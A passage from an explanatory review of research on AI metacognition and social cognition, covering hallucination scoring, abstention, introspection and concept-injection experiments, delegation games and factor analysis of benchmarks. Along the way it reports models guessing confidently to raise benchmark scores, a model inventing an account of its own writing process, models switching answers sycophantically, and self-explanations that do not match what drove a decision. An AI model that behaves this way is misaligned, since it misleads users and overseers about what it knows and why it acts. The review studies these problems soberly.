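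In the 2026 paper, two of OpenAI's models show the effect of the scoring. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong over three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer mistakes.

In one experiment with a simple way of reducing false statements, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a standard leaderboard would have shown it getting worse. But with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. These figures imply that the share of questions it got wrong fell from about 44% to 14%.

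Kalai and colleagues would state the scoring in the question and use several penalties. A model could then guess when mistakes cost nothing and abstain when they are expensive, and it would not have to sacrifice accuracy to be careful. When the instructions stated the scoring, the method of comparing two answers improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0. (At 0, the model used the comparison to choose the better answer, because it had no reason to abstain.)

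Simple arithmetic shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it is harder to establish that this is why models guess. The experiment shows that a developer who cares about leaderboards has a reason to reject a useful improvement, but not how often developers have done so. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with different scoring and compare their behaviour on new questions. Other causes are also plausible. For example, people who rate responses during training may prefer confident ones.

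The 2025 paper also argues that some false statements are likely even before a model is tested on any benchmark. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that such a model makes these mistakes because it is well calibrated, meaning that it gives pieces of text roughly the right probability of occurring. This is different from judging the accuracy of its own answers. A model that says "I don't know" more often than its training text does would be poorly calibrated in their sense but could still state its confidence accurately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, says that false statements are avoidable, because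 a model can abstain.

### Caution as an ability or a trained policy

A model can become more cautious without getting any better at judging itself. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right but abstains on 20. If it chooses those 20 at random, it will get about 56 right and 24 wrong. If it can tell which answers are doubtful, it might get 70 right and 10 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the first case scores about −40 and the second scores 30. Answering every question would score −50, so abstaining at random still gains about 10 points.

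Some measures of hallucination reward abstaining at random much more. The blog Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on an Artificial Analysis knowledge benchmark, the highest accuracy at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. The blog's description implies that this rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. By that measure, the model in the example would have a rate of 100% if it answered everything and 55% if it abstained on 20 questions at random. When a new model's hallucination rate falls sharply, as GPT-6 Astra's reportedly did, the developer may have improved the model's self-knowledge or only made it abstain more often.

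A model's decision to abstain depends on both an ability and a policy. The ability is how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the policy is the level of confidence below which it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates the two separately. Models such as GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with four options each, then received the same questions with the added option of not answering. The researchers estimated each model's implicit confidence threshold by comparing its decisions to abstain with its earlier confidence and the difficulty of the questions.

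Developers can change the policy by changing the rewards in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), many training methods reward right answers, allow abstention and penalise mistakes by a fixed amount. The model then learns one level of caution for every task, although a person drafting quiz questions and a nurse checking a dose need different levels. An earlier method stated a confidence target in the instructions, but its developers reported that the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets.

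Choosing how confident to be before answering is part of metacognitive control, so a test of metacognition should not ignore that choice. Testers can vary the stated penalty for mistakes and check whether the model abstains more when the penalty is higher, and whether the answers it withholds are mostly wrong. A model that is equally cautious at every penalty would fail the first check. A model that abstains at random, but more often when the penalty is higher, would pass the first check and fail the second.

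*I-CALM* (2026) notes that much research on abstention uses questions nobody could answer, such as ones with missing information. A model can learn to recognise these from their wording. To test whether it can recognise the limits of its own knowledge, testers need ordinary questions with known answers, including some the model can't answer correctly.

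## Whether models know their own states and act on that knowledge

A model can have well-calibrated confidence without using any information about itself. Suppose someone asks who was mayor of a small town in 1911. A model could learn from its training text that people usually get such questions wrong. If it then gave low confidence on all such questions, its confidence would separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. But another model that had learned the same pattern could assign the same confidence.

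Researchers test whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. The outsider is usually a second model, which is shown examples of the first model's behaviour and asked the same questions. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it may be using internal information.

### Predicting one's own answers

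Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an early test of whether models can predict their own answers. They described a prompt to a model and asked about some property of the answer it would give. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

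The models were poor at predicting their own behaviour to begin with, so the researchers trained each one further on 30,000 examples of it. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so greater capability cannot explain why each model predicted itself better than the other did.

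In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a Claude model's answers. They gave it no new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It was therefore not relying only on memorised facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would say and then extract the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which matters much more to users than the second letter of a word. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and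 GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

A model might also have this advantage only because it resembles itself more than the outsider does, since any two models differ in what they have learned. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of which were nearly identical. The closest pairs differed only in the random numbers from which their training began.

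The researchers took pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical and measured each model's preference in two ways. They recorded the probability the model gave to each sentence, and they asked it questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect about its knowledge of grammar, its answers should agree with its own probabilities more than with those of a nearly identical model.

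For the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a near twin's probabilities predicted a model's answers about as well as the model's own did. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models did well on grammar whether tested by their answers or their probabilities, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. The result was the same when they chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense text, where there was no right answer for the models to agree on.

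The two studies are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues tested only open models and looked for an ability that had appeared without such training. A better test would train two nearly identical models as Binder and colleagues did and use prompts on which the two behave differently. If each model predicted itself better than it predicted the other, similarity would no longer be a likely explanation.

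### Planting a concept inside a model

A researcher can also change a model's internal state and test whether the model detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models by changing their activations, the numbers that represent a text inside a model.

Lindsey found the activation pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a new conversation, in which he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded only if it reported a thought before mentioning bread and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason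 could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer (stage of processing) and strength for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect an injected thought. Injection also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

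Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can catch a mistake. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated reply, such as "bread", on its behalf. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called the reply an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model more often claimed the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the concept of bread after the reply, did not have the same effect.

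The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on how odd the word looked in the text. This is good evidence of monitoring, although the same experiment shows how easily a researcher can make the monitoring give a wrong result. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models use several mechanisms for different kinds of introspection.

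### What the models detect

Other researchers have reproduced the main result in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

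The models were much worse at identifying the injected thought, with accuracy peaking at 13.9% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Even the correct answers may not come from introspection, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it.

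Some of the controls also weaken the case that models detect injected concepts. At many layers, a model with an injected concept was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. With a strong injection at one of the more favourable layers, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it affirmed either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole result.

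How a developer trains a model to talk about itself also affects the score. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that before its chat training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so it could not tell them apart. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to do so first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

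Gemma seems to answer "no" by default and to report an injection only when the injection suppresses the internal features that produce this answer. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives only from 0% to 7.3%. A low score can therefore mean that a model has learned to deny having thoughts. Scores also depend on the instructions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that adding background information about introspection lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's.

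*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers the most direct criticism of Lindsey's design. In that design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so the model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Asked to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

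This shows that the models could not identify the source of the disturbance. They may still have known something about their states, because a prompt about an obsession presumably changes a model's activations too. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the contents of its states without knowing how those contents got there. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

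They found a clearer fault in a test by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. For one kind of label, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. For another, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label once the labels no longer reflected the meaning of the text. The original scores were therefore not evidence of privileged access.

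Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the program's state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. Singh and colleagues want evidence from a model's internals that a separate process in it represents what the rest of the model is doing. Lindsey also lists such a representation among his criteria for introspection, but says his experiments do not demonstrate it directly.

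Whether this matters depends on what the self-report is for. An engineer who needs to know when a model has gone wrong could rely on the threshold program if it worked in every situation she cared about. Burnell and colleagues define abilities by what a system can accomplish, so they would also have little reason to ask for more. A philosopher asking whether the model is aware of its own states would have reason to ask for more.

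### When a self-report counts

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) sets a lower standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The paper applies this definition to two cases involving Google's Gemini models.

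In the first case, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its writing process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times while revising it, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this as introspection because the model was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work. Parts of the account might loosely match something that happened inside the model, but that would not show that the internal process caused the account.

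The second case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The user sets it outside the conversation, so the model cannot find it in the prompt. But temperature affects how predictable or strange the model's text is, so the model can estimate the setting from that text. Comșa and Shanahan accept a correct estimate as a minimal example of introspection, presumably without any conscious experience.

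Comșa and Shanahan's examples also show why one correct report proves little. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly estimated that the temperature was low, but a model that always guessed "low" would have been right too. At a high temperature, the same prompt produced a denial that it had such a setting. Because Comșa and Shanahan wanted to clarify the concept rather than measure the ability, they did not need to rule out such guessing. Measuring the ability would require varying the temperature and checking that the estimates changed with it.

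The temperature case fails the test of privileged access, because a person who read the same text could make the same estimate. It also fails Lindsey's criteria, which exclude anything a model infers from its own output. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard from another 2025 paper, by Song and others, under which a model must report its state more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation. The temperature case meets this standard only if the model reads its own text better than others do. Comșa and Shanahan would reply that people also learn much about themselves by observing what they do, and that some theorists explain human introspection this way.

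### Acting on one's own confidence

A model's behavior can also show self-knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a method based on studies of animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

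Suppose a model and its teammate would each get 60 of 100 questions right, and the teammate is equally likely to be right about any of them. If the model gives the teammate exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong itself, the teammate gets about 24 of them right and the team scores about 84. If the model gives the teammate 40 questions at random, the team scores about 60, no more than either would alone.

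Ackerman tested models from six developers on questions about science and general facts. He first recorded each model's answers outside the game. He then measured how well a model's earlier success on a question predicted its decision to answer it in the game, controlling for clues such as the question's topic and length. He also asked models with available token probabilities what share of college-educated people would know the answer, which controls for much of a question's general difficulty.

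Many models still made some use of their own confidence, and newer ones tended to do better. The effects were small, and no partial correlation exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. A second measure used how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers instead of its earlier success. This measure depends less on whether the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well, and the best model reached almost 0.5.

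General clues about a question's difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own confidence did, and models sometimes used these clues badly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

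A model could know which of its answers are doubtful and still do poorly in the game because it is reluctant to delegate. OpenAI's models usually answered more questions themselves than was best for the team, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate who had got everything right. As with abstention, a tester has to separate a model's ability to judge its answers from its general tendency to delegate.

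Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question it has already answered in another session, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different answer. It can't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it chose. In a control version, the model is told only that its response was "lost in transmission" and is asked to choose again.

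Many models changed their answers more often in the real game than in the control, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase. Ackerman found that guessing, choosing implausible options and adding random variation did not explain the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions. The models also changed their answers more when they had been less certain at first. A person who could reconstruct her earlier answer would avoid it most easily when she had been sure of it, so the models may be doing something different.

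### Correcting mistakes and allotting effort

The Second Chance Game also tests correction with outside feedback, since the tester has already found the error. Nearly all the models did better than random guessing on their second attempt at questions they had got wrong, so they had some relevant knowledge that their first answers did not reflect. But this is not evidence that they could have found their mistakes unaided.

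A model that is told which of its answers are wrong can seem good at correcting itself even if it only guesses. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the tester tells it which 30 it got wrong. If it picks at random from the three remaining options on each, it will get about 10 more right, and its score will rise to about 80. Without feedback, it has to reconsider all 100 answers. If it corrects 9 wrong answers but changes 9 right answers to wrong ones, its score will still be 70. Testers should therefore report both of these counts as well as the overall change in score.

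The request to reconsider can also distort the result. Binder and colleagues treat switching an answer after "Are you sure?" as a form of sycophancy, since a model may give way to the user without having found a mistake. Ackerman's message about the lost response is a better control because it doesn't imply that the answer was wrong. A model that finds its own errors should change wrong answers more often than right ones after a neutral message.

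Kalai and colleagues improved every model they tested by having it answer twice and compare the results, a kind of correction without outside feedback. But the researchers decided that the model should check every answer. A model with good metacognitive control would choose the answers that rechecking is most likely to improve. Testers could measure this by giving a model 100 questions, letting it recheck only 20 answers, and comparing the improvement with the gains from rechecking 20 answers chosen at random and 20 chosen by another model.

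The same design would also test how well a model divides its effort. If a model has a limited amount of reasoning for a set of questions, it should reason longer on those where this is likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. These may not be the hardest questions, since some may be beyond the model however long it tries. Gong and colleagues found that o3's score on nested beliefs fell at higher effort settings, so more reasoning does not always help. The testers chose those settings, however, so the result does not show how well o3 would have divided its own effort.

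### Whether written reasoning is self-monitoring

Reasoning models often write remarks such as "wait, that can't be right" and then change course. This looks like monitoring followed by control. In a simple example from one of Lindsey's trials, a model with an injected concept denied detecting anything and described its state as its "typical amphitheaters". It noticed the slip only after writing it down, then remarked that it was odd and reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

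A person who does a long sum on paper can catch a mistake by rereading the page. It is reasonable to call this monitoring, because she is checking her own work and changing what she does next. But it does not require privileged access to her own mind, since a colleague could read the same page. A model can therefore monitor itself by checking its written reasoning, without introspecting.

Writing out its reasoning may improve a model's answer even if the model never evaluates a step, because writing more gives it more computation before it commits to an answer. Its remarks about being unsure may only imitate how people write when they solve problems. To test whether a model is checking its work, testers could change one step in its reasoning to an error and let it continue. If it is checking, it should express doubt and go back more often after the error than after a harmless change of wording.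 Testers could also replace the reasoning with filler of the same length. Any improvement that remained would have to come from the extra computation, because filler contains no steps to check.

Some evidence suggests that models' written explanations do not reliably describe what drives their decisions. In the Delegate Game, Claude Opus 4.1 often explained why it was answering or delegating, but its explanations contradicted one another, sometimes within a single response. *Latent Introspection* cites a 2023 finding that models invented explanations for predictions that misleading features of the prompt had caused. Writing out its reasoning can still help a model solve a problem, but a user should not treat that reasoning as a record of why the model reached its answer.

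### Reliable or narrow self-knowledge

None of these experiments found reliable self-knowledge, meaning self-knowledge that is accurate for many kinds of state, works without special training or a carefully chosen prompt, and guides what the model does. Binder and colleagues' results support a narrow ability to predict short answers after training, Ackerman's support a weak ability to act on confidence, and Lindsey's support an occasional ability to detect a disturbance. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer or more capable models did better in several of the experiments, so current models may have more self-knowledge than these results suggest.

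Some of the best evidence that models have narrow self-knowledge comes from a study by Plunkett et al., which Lindsey and Singh et al. both describe. Plunkett et al. trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for each consideration. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from general knowledge. Singh et al. note that the models may still have been reporting information about themselves stored during training, rather than monitoring a decision as they made it.

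Random assignment could also make Ackerman's Delegate Game a stricter test. Researchers could invent 1,000 obscure facts about imaginary people and train two copies of a model on different random halves. Each copy would then play the game with questions about all 1,000 facts. No question would be harder than another for a general reader, so a copy could delegate well only by using information about what it had learned.

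A copy could still rely on a simple cue, answering whenever a name seemed familiar. Lindsey mentions an earlier case study in which a model seemed to use one mechanism to recognise a person it knew about and another to retrieve facts about that person. The researchers should therefore make all the names equally familiar, for example by training both copies on other facts about every person. A copy that relied on familiarity would then answer too many questions about facts it had never seen, while one that could tell whether it had the particular fact would delegate those questions.

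To distinguish reliable self-knowledge from a narrow trick, the researchers should then change the task without further training. They could ask the copies which skills they had learned, let them choose which answers to recheck, or give them a teammate who was good at different subjects. They could also look for the internal signal that predicts delegation and alter it without changing the stored facts. If this changed the copies' decisions in all these tasks but not their answers, it would be strong evidence that they use a general signal about their own knowledge. If it changed their decisions only in the original game, the ability would be narrow, even if they played that game well.

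## Whether the two abilities are distinct and predict performance

A separate score for social cognition or metacognition adds little if it rises and falls with the score for reasoning. Suppose a reasoning score and a social score each correlate at 0.6 with how well AI systems do some job, so each alone accounts for 36% of the variation in job results. Together they account for 38% if they correlate at 0.9 with each other, but 55% if they correlate at only 0.3.

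Even a very high correlation would not prove that the two abilities are the same. The strength of people's left and right legs is closely correlated, but an injury can weaken one leg and not the other. Burnell and colleagues want a profile partly to diagnose weaknesses, so a second score could still be useful for the unusual system in which one ability is much weaker than the other.

### What a table of correlations can show

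Factor analysis, the statistical method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, starts from a table of correlations between tests. The table below covers four of the 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early factor analysis of language models. Ryan Burnell later led the DeepMind framework.

| | GSM8K | MATH | NaturalQuestions | XSUM |
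|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| NaturalQuestions (questions about a passage) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.88 |
| XSUM (summaries of news articles) | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1 |

If a single ability explained all four sets of scores, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings on that ability:

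r_ij = λ_i × λ_j

This gives a simple check. There are three ways to divide the four tests into two pairs. For each way, multiply the correlations within the two pairs. Each product then contains all four loadings once, so all three products should be equal:

- The two maths tests, and the two reading tests: 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84
- GSM8K with NaturalQuestions, and MATH with XSUM: 0.67 × 0.53 = 0.36
- GSM8K with XSUM, and MATH with NaturalQuestions: 0.41 × 0.72 = 0.30

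The products are far from equal, which suggests at least two abilities, one for maths and one for reading. A similar argument for a separate social ability would need several social tests in different formats, because a single test can differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to social ability. The social tests would have to correlate with one another more strongly than expected from their correlations with reasoning tests.

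### The evidence from people

Psychologists have had trouble finding this pattern. In 1937, Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the early tests of social intelligence, which Thorndike's father had proposed as a separate kind of intelligence in 1920. The best-known test asked people, for example, to choose the best response to a social situation or name the state of mind behind a remark. Thorndike and Stein concluded that this test depended so heavily on verbal skill that it gave little evidence of a separate social ability.

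A high correlation between language models' scores on theory of mind tests and their verbal ability may reflect the tests more than theory of mind itself, because most of these tests are written. A written test of swimming would also correlate with reading, and it would miss much of what makes someone a good swimmer.

Later work gives more support for treating emotional intelligence as a separate ability. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave 688 college students tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, along with tests of reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. The results fitted a model in which emotional intelligence is a broad ability of its own, correlated with the others. But the emotional tests all came from one set, which scores answers by how well they agree with other people's. This shared scoring method could have made the tests correlate with one another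 more than the abilities they measure do.

Metacognition researchers have asked whether people who judge their own answers well in one kind of task also do so in others. Small early studies often found little relation between, for example, how well people judged their own perception and how well they judged their own memory. In 2020, Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 people on four kinds of task and found that metacognitive efficiency correlated across them, which they took as evidence of a general metacognitive ability.

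Measurement error may explain some of the disagreement, since estimates of efficiency are noisy and noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that does not come from noise. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.3, which they could easily miss with a small sample.

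Evidence from humans reasonably supports treating emotional ability as partly separate from reasoning, and gives weaker support for a single metacognitive ability. Measures of metacognitive efficiency adjust for how well someone does the task at hand, but a general metacognitive ability could still be closely related to intelligence.

### The evidence from models

The 2023 factor analysis used results for 29 models from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. Burnell, Hao and colleagues interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The three factors did not fit the data well, scoring 0.70 on a common fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method, designed to work better with small samples, also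 produced three factors.

Models further trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If this training caused both differences, a developer can improve one ability while damaging another, which is a good reason to score abilities separately.

None of the 27 tasks was meant to test social cognition or metacognition. Two come fairly close, and both loaded mainly on the reasoning factor. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, which takes some social judgement. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that to do well on it, a model must avoid relying on a stored but misleading answer, which sounds like metacognitive control. These results weakly suggest that both abilities might group with reasoning, but a proper test would need tasks designed to measure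 them.

The sample is also less informative than 29 unrelated models would be, because OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 made 21 of the models, often in several sizes or versions. Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. They account for more than three quarters of the variation in reasoning scores. The reasoning tasks may therefore correlate largely because one developer's best models were good at all of them.

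Even models from different developers are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text and developers copy one another's methods. If developers all began to train their models on both maths problems and false-belief stories, scores on the two would rise together over time, even if training on one did not improve the other. Factor analysis could then group the two as a single ability, even though they were trained separately.

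A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models from a public leaderboard, but its 12 tests covered only reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the results fitted a statistical model with a general factor that contributed heavily to every benchmark, plus a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. The number of parameters accounted for about 25% of the variation in the general factor. Size therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor, but the amount and quality of training may explain much of the rest.

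These studies can't settle whether social cognition or metacognition is a separate ability in machines, because their tests barely measured either. Kosinski found close agreement between two kinds of false-belief task, but to establish that social cognition is separate, he would also have needed to show that these tasks agreed less with tests of reasoning than with each other.

### Rating what each question demands

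In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They rate each test question for the demands it makes, then estimate a model's abilities from the questions it gets right and wrong, without comparing it with other models. The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

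ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. One covers mind modelling and social cognition. Three cover metacognition, namely identifying relevant information, monitoring and regulating one's thinking, and knowing what one does and does not know. Others cover abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. Two measure how unusual a question is and how long a person would take to answer it. Zhou and colleagues also estimate how hard the answer is to guess.

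They wrote descriptions and three example questions for each level, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 where 1 is perfect agreement. But this agreement doesn't guarantee that a level means the same thing on every scale. According to the supplement to the journal version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), level 4 should mean a question so hard that about 10,000 people would have to try it for a 95% chance that at least one gets it right. Yet in the 2025 paper they suggest level 4 for a simple false-belief story that most five-year-olds understand.

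A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To estimate social ability, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand has a higher level than the social one, because a model might otherwise fail a social question that contained difficult maths. Each estimate uses only one model's results, so adding other models to the study does not change it. Factors, however, can change a lot. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2023 and 2024 factor studies, only months apart, found different factors.

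The simplest way to make a prediction is to compare an ability a with a demand d on each scale:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Suppose a model has a social ability of 3 and a reasoning ability of 5, and a question demands level 4 on the social scale and level 2 on the reasoning scale. The formula gives 0.27 for the social demand and 0.95 for the reasoning demand, so the social demand is the more likely cause of failure. Zhou and colleagues combine the values for all scales into one prediction, using an average that gives more weight to low values.

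A more accurate method is to train a program on a model's past results to predict from the ratings whether the model will get a new question right. The researchers did this for 15 models, from OpenAI's early Babbage to o1, and used the AUC to measure how well the predictions separated the questions each model got right from those it got wrong.

| Ratings used for prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
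|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except unusualness, length and guessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

These are good results for such simple information. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. However, the last row shows that a program can predict much of a model's success without rating social, metacognitive or reasoning demands. The predictions were also less reliable for the strongest models on new benchmarks, partly because few questions were hard enough to challenge them.

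### What the social and metacognitive scales add

Zhou and colleagues tested how much each rating matters by shuffling its values among the questions and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The scale for knowing what one knows mattered most, and the one for identifying relevant information was among the top six. The third metacognition scale, for monitoring and regulating one's thinking, was near the bottom, and the social scale was last.

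The social scale's low rank mostly reflects the choice of questions. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions counted towards the estimates of social ability, and most benchmarks made no social demands. Shuffling a column that consists mostly of zeros changes few predictions, whatever the column measures. The six ratings in the table predict well without the social scale, but this shows only that the scale is unnecessary for predicting results on these benchmarks.

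The high rank of the scale for knowing what one knows is weaker evidence for metacognition than it appears, because the scale may predict failure mainly by identifying questions that require rare knowledge. A question about an obscure fact plausibly gets a high rating on this scale, and models tend to get such questions wrong because they do not know the fact.

ADeLe also does not collect confidence ratings from models, so it cannot distinguish a model that reports low confidence in its wrong answers from an equally accurate one that reports full confidence in every answer. The scale rates how much metacognition a question seems to require, but a correct answer does not show that the model used any.

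Questions that demand more metacognition also tend to demand more abstraction and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that these correlations depend on their choice of benchmarks, and that even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of the other. This is a good reason to keep separate scales for questions, but it doesn't show that the abilities are distinct in models, because every model that meets one demand might also meet the other.

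In their comparison of models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering, including some fairly small ones, did better at logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and mind modelling. This suggests that social ability, as these questions measure it, has more in common with reasoning than with knowledge. But the researchers urge caution about the 300 social questions, and Gong and colleagues found that reasoning helped on some theory-of-mind tests and hurt on others.

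### Where the faculties overlap

Burnell and colleagues write that the building blocks in the DeepMind framework overlap and build on one another, and they do not claim that its faculties are independent. They allow that metacognitive knowledge may be a special case of world knowledge, and that metacognitive control may be an executive function. Their taxonomy also puts parts of social cognition under other faculties, such as social and cultural knowledge under memory and expressing emotion through the voice under generation.

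Their discussion of memory and learning suggests that overlapping abilities deserve separate scores when each can fail without the other. They accept that memory and learning are hard to test separately, but still distinguish them because they can fail independently. A system may recall old facts but be unable to update them, which is a failure of learning, or it may learn a fact and later lose it, which is a failure of memory.

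Metacognitive monitoring is fairly easy to distinguish from task performance. In Servajean and Servajean's study, for example, GPT-5 and DeepSeek judged equally well whether phrases were positive, but GPT-5's confidence better reflected the evidence.

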